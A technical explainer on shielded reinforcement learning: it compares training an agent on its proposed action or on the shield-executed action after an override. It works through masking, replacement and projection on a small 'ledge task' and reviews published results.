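# Training on proposed or executed actions in shielded reinforcement learning

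## Shields, learners and the two actions in an overridden step

Shielded reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error while a separate module, the shield, checks the agent's actions against a safety rule and lets only permitted ones reach the environment. The proposed action is the one the agent picks, and the executed action is the one that reaches the environment. The two are the same on most steps, and a step on which they differ is called an override.

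*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn to keep energy use low. The tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow, water can come in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the agent proposes to open the valve. Six more litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again, so the shield keeps it shut. The agent then receives a reading of the new water level and a reward that depends on the energy used.

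The agent now has to learn from this step using a learning tuple, which records the state, an action, the reward and the next state. All but the action are observed facts. The action could be "open", which the agent proposed, or "close", which produced the reward and the new level. A designer can enter either action, enter the proposal with a reduced reward, or build two tuples and have the agent learn from both.

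Training on the proposed action rather than the executed one can change the policy the agent learns. The choice also matters for safe interruptibility, the property that an agent's learned policy does not adapt to being overridden. The shield does not determine which action to train on. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes the shield as an action filter that is external to the update rule and that the designer can pair with any learning algorithm.

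Published advice on which action to train on varies. Alshiekh and colleagues learn from the executed action and consider two rewards for the proposed action as well, a punishment or the reward that the executed action earned. Könighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tying the reward to the shield's action rather than the agent's original choice. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the same for the part of the learner that estimates values. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that the right choice depends on the type of algorithm.

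### Decision processes and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each state either a single action or a probability for each action in that state.

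The return is the sum of the rewards from some time t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

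Expected return reflects only what the reward function includes. A designer can add penalties for unsafe actions, but an agent has to take some unsafe actions to learn from those penalties. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even a trained agent acting on its best estimates is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. A shield instead blocks them during and after training.

### What a shield does to an action

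Formally, a shield assigns each state a set of permitted actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states two conditions on the resulting policy. The executed action must always come from the permitted set, and the shield must not change the agent's choice if it is in that set. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly require what they call minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour.

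The shield has to look ahead to decide which actions to permit, because an action can make an accident unavoidable many steps before the accident happens. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the permitted actions before training, using a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and permit an action only if the agent can still stay safe forever after it. If no action meets that standard, a probabilistic shield can permit actions for which the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state within some number of steps is below a threshold.

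Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield can verify that a is safe in s and 0 otherwise. The function never accepts an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one because the model behind it is conservative. An override therefore does not prove that the proposed action would have caused harm.

Krasowski and colleagues sort 47 published works by how the method changes the action, and arrive at three categories.

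Replacement swaps a rejected proposal for some other action:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

Here ψ is a replacement function. It may draw at random from the verified safe actions or call a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. The replacement need not resemble the proposal, but it can take the agent's preferences into account. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions and have the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* selects the permitted action with the highest estimated value.

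Projection picks the permitted action closest to the proposal:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

Replacing a rejected action with the nearest permitted one suits continuous actions such as speeds or forces, where distance has a clear meaning. If the shield permits speeds up to 2 metres a second, proposals of 3 and 5 are both executed as 2. The shield moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the permitted set, so the agent gathers far more experience there than in the interior.

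Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield forbids the most likely one. The mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. This can be very simple to implement. The wrapper in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the learner a true-or-false entry for each action at every training step. With a discrete mask, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so there is no need to choose which to record. Masking is preemptive shielding, while replacement and projection are post-posed because they act after the agent has chosen.

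Shields came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. In 2015 Bloem and others proposed attaching an automatically constructed module to a running system to enforce safety properties. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in 2017 and tested it on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and a water tank. In the driving task the shielded agent never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The term's meaning has since broadened slightly, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies it to any runtime mechanism that suppresses, replaces or reweights actions that may break a safety specification.

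### The ledge task

The effect of the recorded action is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand, such as the ledge task. This task has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. Every episode starts at A.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | detour | 6 | the episode ends | permits it |
| A | ledge | 0 | the agent moves to B | permits it |
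| B | slow | 4 | the episode ends | permits it |
| B | fast | 10 | the episode ends | replaces it with "slow" |

The shield is needed because going fast along the ledge risks damage that the reward does not include. An agent trained only on the reward has no incentive to avoid "fast".

Without the shield, the best policy is to take the ledge and then go fast. Its return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 6 for the detour.

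The shield overrides the agent whenever it proposes "fast" in state B. The environment then executes "slow", gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. The learning tuple has B as its state, 4 as its reward and the end of the episode as its next state. Its action entry can be either the proposed "fast" or the executed "slow".

### Where the action enters each learning rule

Many learning algorithms estimate the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In the unshielded ledge task, the optimal values are 6 for the detour, 9 for the ledge, 4 for "slow" and 10 for "fast". An agent with these values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

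Q-learning estimates the optimal values from experience. After each step it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions b available in the next state. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new target, and the step size η sets how much of the gap the update closes. If the episode has ended, the target is just r.

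SARSA differs in one term. Where Q-learning has the maximum over next actions, SARSA has the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The name comes from the five quantities in the rule: s, a, r, s′, a′.

The two rules give different estimates when the agent explores. Agents commonly choose the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with some small probability, say 10%. In the unshielded ledge task, suppose the estimates at B are already correct. When the agent steps onto the ledge, the Q-learning target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, whatever the agent does next. The SARSA target is 9 if the agent then goes fast and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if it goes slow. With two actions at B, a 10% exploration rate yields "slow" 5% of the time, so SARSA's estimate for the ledge settles around 8.73, which is the correct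 value for an agent that keeps exploring this way.

SARSA is therefore on-policy, meaning that it needs data produced by the policy it is improving. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from other behaviour, including older versions of the policy or the logs of a different controller. Murphy notes that in a finite problem it still converges to the optimal values, provided that every state-action pair keeps occurring and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

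The Q-learning update uses one recorded action, a, but the SARSA update also uses a′. The shield may override the agent at s′ too, in which case a′ could be either the next proposed action or the next executed one.

Large problems need a neural network instead of a table of values, and off-policy learners then usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past tuples from which they draw random batches for updates. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes it as a sliding window, with the oldest samples dropping out as new ones come in. A tuple, with whichever action the designer recorded in it, can be used in many updates before it drops out. The designer can postpone the choice of action by storing both, as Bista does in example code for a safe learner's rollout storage.

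Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, typically the weights of a network, and the simplest version of the method, REINFORCE, changes them after an episode by

θ ← θ + η Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The gradient term points in the direction that makes a_t more likely in s_t, and the return G_t scales it. Actions that led to high returns gain probability relative to others. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from G_t, often an estimate of the state's value, which reduces noise without changing the average direction. The derivation assumes that the agent drew a_t from π, which is true of a proposed action but not of one that the shield substituted.

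Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function that replaces the full return. In advantage actor-critic, or A2C, the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state, and the actor's update uses r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the step went than expected. Methods for continuous actions, such as soft actor-critic, often have a critic that estimates Q(s, a) instead, and use the critic's gradient to move the actor towards actions with higher estimates. In these methods, the recorded action affects the actor only through its effect on the critic.

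Murphy classifies common methods as on-policy or off-policy, and this classification can be compared with where each method uses an action. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single continuous action.

| Method | Type | Actions in the update |
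|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off-policy | the action whose value changes |
| SARSA | on-policy | the action whose value changes, and the next action |
| REINFORCE, A2C, PPO | on-policy | the action whose probability changes |
| DDPG, soft actor-critic | off-policy | the action on which the critic trains |

The distinction between proposed and executed actions matters because a shield that replaces or projects actions changes the distribution of the data. The executed actions no longer follow the agent's current policy, which Krasowski and colleagues observe might be a problem for on-policy algorithms. If the training tuple contains the proposed action, it stays with the current policy but pairs that action with the consequences of another. Storing the executed action instead describes the transition correctly, but trains the agent on an action its policy did not choose.

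## Choosing between a preemptive and a post-posed shield

With discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions can differ only if the shield is post-posed. The designer therefore has to choose the shield's position before deciding which action to train on.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that a preemptive shield that masks discrete actions has to check every action in every state the agent visits, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. A post-posed shield with a fallback controller needs only one safe action, however many actions the agent could have proposed.

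### Masking the policy

In symbols, the masked and rescaled policy is:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s)

As before, φ is the safety function, and the denominator is the total probability that the original policy gives to safe actions.

Policy networks usually output a score for each action, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual implementation, which overwrites each forbidden action's score with a large negative number. In their example, four actions have equal scores and so a probability of 0.25 each. Forbidding the third raises the others to 0.33. Suppose the agent then picks the first action and receives a return of 1. The policy-gradient update moves the four scores in these directions:

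| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the original probabilities | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Using the masked probabilities | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the second row is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy.

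The proof covers only updates that use the masked probabilities. A program can easily sample from the masked policy but compute the update from the original one. Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake on a resource-gathering task in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. On the largest map, the PPO agent needed 49% of its training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for an agent that used the mask for both sampling and updates. Its policy also changed far more between updates than in any other setting. Its final score was only slightly lower on the largest map (38.5 against 40), and on the smallest map it was higher. Each setting had only four training runs, so the instability is a clearer result than the differences in final score.

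The same experiments compared masking invalid actions with letting the agent attempt them and penalising it for doing so. Masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map. On the three larger maps, no penalty size produced an average return above 1. This result does not transfer directly to post-posed shields, because the game discards an invalid action, whereas a shield executes another action in its place. An agent that mostly proposes unsafe actions can still make progress if the replacements are useful.

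### Masking the Q-learning target

A Q-learner needs the mask in two places. It has to choose among safe actions only, whether it is exploring or taking the action with the highest estimate. Its target also contains a maximum over next actions, and this too should cover only the safe ones:

r + γ max Q(s′, b), over actions b with φ(s′, b) = 1

The ledge task shows what can go wrong without the second mask. Suppose a preemptive shield removes "fast" from the list at B. The agent never tries "fast" there, so the estimate for that action stays at its starting value. If the table starts at zero, the highest estimate at B is the 4 for "slow", and the missing mask does no harm. If the table starts at 10, which a designer might choose to encourage exploration, the target for the ledge is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent then prefers the ledge to the detour, which is worth 6, and earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 every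 time. More training does not help, because no experience updates the estimate for "fast". With the mask in the target, the ledge gets its correct value of 3.6 and the agent takes the detour.

Neural networks make the problem harder to predict, since their estimate for an untried action depends on what they have learned about other states and actions. A replay buffer filled before the designer added the shield can also cause the problem, because it would contain steps on which "fast" earned 10. SARSA avoids the error without a special rule, because its target uses the next action the agent actually takes, which comes from the safe list.

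Krasowski and colleagues give the masked target for deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning, but do not test what happens without it. A learner with a replay buffer has to store the next state's mask in each tuple or recompute it during the update.

### Masking continuous actions

A mask cannot remove continuous actions one by one, so most continuous masks compress the whole action range into the permitted set. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the range linearly. If the agent can propose any value from −5 to 5 and the shield permits −2 to 2, the mask multiplies each proposal by 0.4. A proposal of 5 becomes 2, and a proposal of 1 becomes 0.4 even though 1 was already safe.

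The continuous mask changes the proposed action on almost every step, even though the shield is preemptive. This also makes the executed action a poor one to record. If the learner credits an executed action of 0.4 with the reward and later proposes 0.4, the mask turns it into 0.16, which is not the action that earned the reward. Krasowski and colleagues warn of this inconsistency and train their continuously masked agent on the proposed action instead.

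*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends continuous masking from boxes to other convex sets, using three methods. The ray mask moves each proposal towards the centre of the permitted set, by an amount that depends on how far the set extends in the proposal's direction. With the generator mask, the agent chooses a point in a cube, and a matrix maps that point into the permitted set. The distributional mask sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the permitted set and rescales the rest.

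The ray mask's mapping does not depend on the policy's parameters. Stolz and colleagues use this to show that the PPO gradient is the same whether the programmer treats the mask as part of the policy or the environment. The program can therefore use the original policy's probability for the proposal or the masked policy's probability for the executed action. It should not use the original policy's probability for the executed action.

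The distributional mask is the closest match to a discrete mask, because the agent draws directly from the permitted set and the proposed and executed actions are the same. But rescaling the distribution adds a term to the gradient that is hard to compute. Stolz and colleagues omit this term, effectively the same shortcut that Huang and Ontañón tested with discrete actions, and suggest that the resulting bias may explain the method's slightly worse convergence.

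They also compared the masks with a post-posed shield that replaces each rejected action with a random permitted one. All agents used PPO. The results varied by task:

| Task | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal around an obstacle | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Stabilise a 2D quadrotor | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Stabilise a 3D quadrotor | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
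| Two-legged walking | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to run |

Stolz and colleagues infer from the first three tasks that masking outperforms replacement when the permitted set is not too small a share of all actions. That share was 70% in the obstacle task and about a quarter in the quadrotor tasks. But masking also did better by a wide margin in the walking task, where the share was only about 8%, so size alone cannot explain the pattern. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement outperformed masking on their own quadrotor task, averaged over five algorithms. Their mask could represent only boxes centred in the action space, so it may have excluded many safe actions.

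### What a post-posed shield executes

A post-posed shield can replace a forbidden action in several ways, and each gives a different distribution of executed actions. Suppose an agent chooses speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres per second with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the shield forbids 3.

| Rule for a proposal of 3 | Executes 0 | Executes 1 | Executes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fallback (stop) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
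| Random safe action | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Projection to the nearest safe speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| First safe action in the agent's ranking | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mask, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The ranking row assumes that the agent ranks its remaining options by probability. None of the post-posed rules in the table reproduces the masked policy, but a shield that resampled from the agent's policy until it drew a safe action would reproduce it exactly.

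A fixed fallback needs the least computation, and Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible rule when there is no time to compute the set of safe actions. But it gives the agent a lot of experience of one action. Random replacement spreads that experience evenly, which encourages exploration but makes it harder to exploit what the agent has learned. The evidence on which works better is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study in which a failsafe controller outperformed random replacement, but they say random replacement may do better where safe actions are easy to sample.

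Projection tends to put the executed action on the edge of the set of safe actions. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, this often left few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors also sometimes meant the projection had no solution, so the shield needed a backup.

Ranking several actions lets the agent influence which action replaces an unsafe one. In the version that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the shield picks an action outside the agent's ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. They tested this with Q-learning in a 15×9 grid world, where a robot had to visit two regions in order while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. The agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. When it proposed only one action, it settled on a worse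 path. The longer ranking also let the agent update its values for up to four actions after an override instead of two, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better replacements.

A post-posed shield leaves forbidden actions in the policy, and this can affect states where those actions are safe. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse the effect for agents that train without a mask. Their example is a corridor leading to a staircase, where "descend" is useless until the agent reaches the stairs. Each update in the corridor makes "descend" less likely there. Because the policy uses the same parameters everywhere, the action also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent has not yet seen. For a policy whose scores are linear in a set of shared features, they prove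 that after T updates

π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the suppression from each update. The proof requires the features of the staircase to overlap with those of the corridor. It also requires the invalid action to be strictly worse than the best valid one in every state visited.

The second requirement makes the shield's choice of replacement action matter, a consequence Zabounidis and colleagues do not discuss. If the learner trains on its proposals, a rejected proposal earns whatever the replacement earns. A poor replacement therefore makes the proposal look worse than the best safe action, which allows suppression. If the shield always executed the best safe action, the proposal would look equally good and the theorem would not apply.

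### When shielded learning converges

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that shielding preserves the convergence guarantees of the learning algorithm. They combine the shield and the environment into a single decision process, the product MDP, whose states pair a state of the environment with a state of the shield. For a preemptive shield, this is the original process with the unsafe actions removed. For a post-posed shield, every proposal remains available but a rejected one has the consequences of its replacement. If ρ(b | s, a) is the probability that the shield executes b after rejecting a, the new transition probabilities are

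P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the shield permits a in s, and Σ_b ρ(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, b) otherwise

The expected reward changes in the same way. In the ledge task, "fast" at B becomes an action that earns 4 and ends the episode. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs will converge to the best policy available under the shield.

The argument has two conditions. The first is that the learner can observe the shield's state wherever that state affects what the shield does. In the water tank, the valve has to stay in each new position for three seconds. With 50 litres in the tank and the valve open, the shield lets the agent close the valve if it opened three seconds ago, but not if it opened one second ago. A learner that observes only the water level would get different results from the same proposal at the same level, so the process it observes would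 no longer be Markov. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore feed the shield's state to the learner. This is unnecessary if the current state of the environment determines which actions are safe, as with a rule against driving into walls.

The second condition is that the replacement distribution stays fixed during training, though it may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's ranking. A fixed fallback, uniform random replacement and projection all qualify if the permitted set itself does not change. A ranking also qualifies if the analysis treats the whole ranking as the agent's action. A shield that uses the agent's current value estimates to pick the best safe action does not qualify, because those estimates change as the agent learns. The agent may still converge, but that does not follow from this argument.

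The product MDP also treats the proposal as the action. A learner that records the executed action estimates something different, so its convergence needs a separate argument.

### Adding or removing a shield after training

A post-posed shield can protect a policy that has already finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this its big advantage, since the policy doesn't need to know that the shield exists. A mask applied during training cannot help a policy that is already trained.

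The drawback is that the policy may rely on actions that the shield forbids. An agent trained on the ledge task without a shield takes the ledge to go fast. If the designer then adds the shield, the agent still takes the ledge but has to go slow, and earns 3.6 instead of the 6 available from the detour.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) measured this loss on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete events. They use "post-shield" for a shield added after training, whereas a post-posed shield can also operate during training. In their cruise-control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The agent trained under a preemptive shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that trained without a shield and got one afterwards. Agents trained under the shield also did better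 in the other tasks, which included a voltage converter and an oil pump.

Choosing better replacements recovered little of the difference. The baseline picked at random among the safe actions, and Brorholt and colleagues tried three alternatives:

| Shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added afterwards, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added afterwards, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
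| Added afterwards, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added afterwards, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Present during training | 6,912 | n/a |

Following the agent's own preferences was slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because the agent had learned its value estimates without a shield, so they were based on being able to take unsafe actions later. The experiment supports having the shield in place during training, but does not show whether it should be preemptive or post-posed.

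*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) corrects the estimates at deployment instead. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and trains on steps simulated with that model. The paper's shield first checks whether the agent's policy will remain safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the value estimates for nearby states and updates the copy by simulation. Each simulated action passes through a basic shield, and the update credits the proposed action with the outcome of whichever action the basic shield would execute. The agent then uses the updated copy to choose an action, which the basic shield checks again.

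The agents trained in small grid worlds whose layout was then changed. One test added obstacles across the learned path, and the other closed a gate that reopened at the third time step. The table gives the number of steps taken as a multiple of the minimum possible.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the proposal is unsafe | never arrives | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.07 |
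| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Retrain the agent | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Stopping was the best rule at the gate only because the gate soon opened. If the gate had stayed shut, the agent would have waited indefinitely, as it did in front of the new obstacles. Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way round them. Jin and colleagues argue that the local estimates converge to the best values under the shield if the model is complete, the horizon is long enough and the environment does not change. A longer horizon takes more computation. In the obstacle test, increasing N from 1 to 2 raised the time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

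An agent trained with a mask can perform worse when the mask is removed. Huang and Ontañón found that the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on their smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agent tried to command units it could not select in about 150 of its 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that a masked agent has no reason to learn which states allow an action, because the mask always provides this information. They trained the network to predict the mask as an additional task, and used its predictions when the true mask was no longer available. The agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask, compared with 43.9 with the true one. However, a predicted mask can be wrong, so it does not provide the safety guarantee of a verified shield.

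## What each learning tuple teaches a Q-learner

Q-learning updates the value of the action in the learning tuple, so the designer's choice of tuple after an override determines the values the agent gives forbidden actions. Those values matter even if the environment never executes a forbidden action, because the agent picks its proposals by value and the learning target includes a maximum over next actions.

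Alshiekh and colleagues were the first to discuss this choice for shielded agents. They note that the shield has to stay on after training, whether the rejected proposal gets the executed action's reward or a punishment. An agent given the reward never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and one that is punished may still have some in its final policy.

Krasowski and colleagues later grouped the possible learning tuples into four types. In the table, a_p is the proposed action, a_e is the executed action, r is the reward for a_e, and c is a penalty.

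| Option | What the learner records after an override | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed-action tuple | (s, a_p, r, s′) | naive |
| Penalty tuple | (s, a_p, r − c, s′) | adaption penalty |
| Executed-action tuple | (s, a_e, r, s′) | safe action |
| Both | (s, a_p, r − c, s′) and (s, a_e, r, s′) | both |

All four rows are identical on steps without an override. When c is zero, the last row matches the version in which Alshiekh and colleagues give the proposed and executed actions the same reward.

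Krasowski and colleagues also list 17 general-purpose methods that use replacement or projection. Six of them train on penalty tuples, five on proposed-action tuples, two on executed-action tuples and none on both. The other four do not fit the classification, for example because the shield operates only after training. They classify the method of Alshiekh and colleagues under executed-action tuples, although its grid-world agent also updated the values of rejected proposals.

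### Proposed-action tuples and the shielded problem

With a proposed-action tuple, the learner treats the shield as part of the environment. In the ledge task, it records that "fast" at B earns 4 and ends the episode, which is what happens when an agent proposes "fast" there.

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) wrap the environment in code that checks each action the agent submits. If the action is unsafe, the wrapper replaces it with a random safe one. The agent gets back only the next state and the reward, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. They prove that an algorithm that finds the best policy in the original environment will find the best safe policy in the wrapped one. Their proof applies the product-MDP argument to the wrapper.

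The Q-learning target needs no mask in this case. Suppose the shield rejects a_p in state s and executes each permitted action b with probability ρ(b | s, a_p). The optimal value of the rejected proposal is then

Q\*(s, a_p) = Σ_b ρ(b | s, a_p) Q\*(s, b) ≤ max Q\*(s, b), over actions b that the shield permits in s

A rejected proposal's value is an average of the permitted actions' values, so it can tie with the best permitted action but cannot beat it. The maximum over all actions therefore equals the maximum over permitted ones. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for continuous actions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The optimal values are the same whether the designer treats the projection as part of the environment or the policy.

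In the ledge task, "fast" and "slow" at B both end up with a value of 4. The ledge is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the detour 6, so the agent takes the detour, which is the best policy under the shield.

Because of the tie at B, the agent has no reason to stop proposing "fast" there. If it reaches B, the number of overrides depends on how the program breaks ties. Markgraf and colleagues call it action aliasing when several proposals lead to the same executed action and so earn the same return.

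Whether there is a tie depends on what the shield executes. Suppose B had a third action, "medium", which the shield permits and which earns 7 and ends the episode. The best policy under the shield would then be to take the ledge and go at medium speed, for a return of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The value of proposing "fast" would depend on the replacement rule:

| Shield's replacement for "fast" | Value of proposing "fast" | Value of proposing "medium" |
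|---|---|---|
| Always "slow" | 4 | 7 |
| Random permitted action | 5.5 | 7 |
| Best permitted action | 7 | 7 |

With either of the first two rules, the agent learns to propose "medium" and the overrides stop even without a penalty. If the shield always executes the best permitted action, the agent can keep proposing "fast" without losing reward.

### Penalising the proposal and updating twice

A penalty breaks the tie between "fast" and "slow". In the original two-action version of B, a penalty of 1 lowers the value of "fast" to 3 and leaves "slow" at 4, so the agent learns to propose "slow". The ledge keeps its value of 3.6 because the maximum in its target is now the value of "slow", which carries no penalty.

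Recording both tuples leads to the same final values, 3 for "fast" and 4 for "slow", but the agent gets there sooner. Suppose all values start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the agent proposes "fast" on its first three visits to B. The values are then:

| Option | "fast" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed-action tuple | 3.5 | 0 |
| Penalty tuple, penalty of 1 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Executed-action tuple | 0 | 3.5 |
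| Both, penalty of 1 | 2.63 | 3.5 |

With the penalty tuple alone, the agent has gone slow three times but its value for "slow" is still zero. It will keep proposing "fast" until exploration makes it propose "slow". With both tuples, it would prefer "slow" after a single override, when the values are 1.5 for "fast" and 2 for "slow". Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use the second tuple.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, also update twice but treat the rejected proposal differently. Their system has a task policy, which maximises reward, and a backup policy, which minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. If the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, the learner first moves that action's value towards zero. The backup policy then picks another action, the environment executes it, and the learner updates its value in the usual way. The target for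 an action a in state s is therefore

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) if the shield permits a in s, and 0 otherwise

They prove that repeated updates with this target converge to the optimal values under the shield's restrictions. The proof requires a discount factor below 1 and rewards that are bounded and never negative. With such rewards, every permitted action is worth at least zero, so a rejected action, which is valued at zero, can at most tie for the maximum. Setting rejected actions to zero therefore has the same effect as masking them.

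Negative rewards would break this. If "slow" earned −4, a zero for "fast" would make "fast" look like the better choice at B, and the ledge would get a value of 0 instead of −3.6. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments, a media-streaming task, gave an average return of about −21, so the theorem does not cover it unless the designer shifts the rewards. A proposed-action tuple does not have this problem, since "fast" would get the same −4 as its replacement.

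### Executed-action tuples and the values they never update

An executed-action tuple accurately describes the unshielded environment, since going slow at B earns 4 with or without a shield. Krasowski and colleagues consider this an advantage. They suggest that the tuple may suit off-policy learners such as Q-learning better than on-policy ones, because off-policy learners can update on actions that did not come from the current policy.

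Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the optimal values of the unshielded environment if the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that never fails violates this condition, because it replaces "fast" at B every time the agent proposes it, even during random exploration.

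The value of "fast" therefore stays at its starting value, q₀, as it did when a preemptive shield removed the action from the list. In effect, the learner solves an imaginary version of the task in which "fast" earns q₀ and ends the episode. What the agent does depends on q₀:

- If q₀ is below 4, the agent proposes "slow" at B and values the ledge correctly at 3.6.
- If q₀ is above 4, the agent proposes "fast" whenever it reaches B, however often the shield overrides it. It also overvalues the ledge, at 0.9 q₀.
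- If 0.9 q₀ is above 6, which means a q₀ above about 6.67, the agent takes the ledge instead of the detour and earns 3.6 instead of 6.

The table compares the final values under each option.

| Option | "fast" at B | "slow" at B | Ledge | Detour | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed-action tuple | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty tuple or both, penalty of 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Executed-action tuple, q₀ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 6 |
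| Executed-action tuple, q₀ = 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Executed-action tuple, q₀ = 10 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Executed-action tuple, q₀ = 10, masked target | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 6 |

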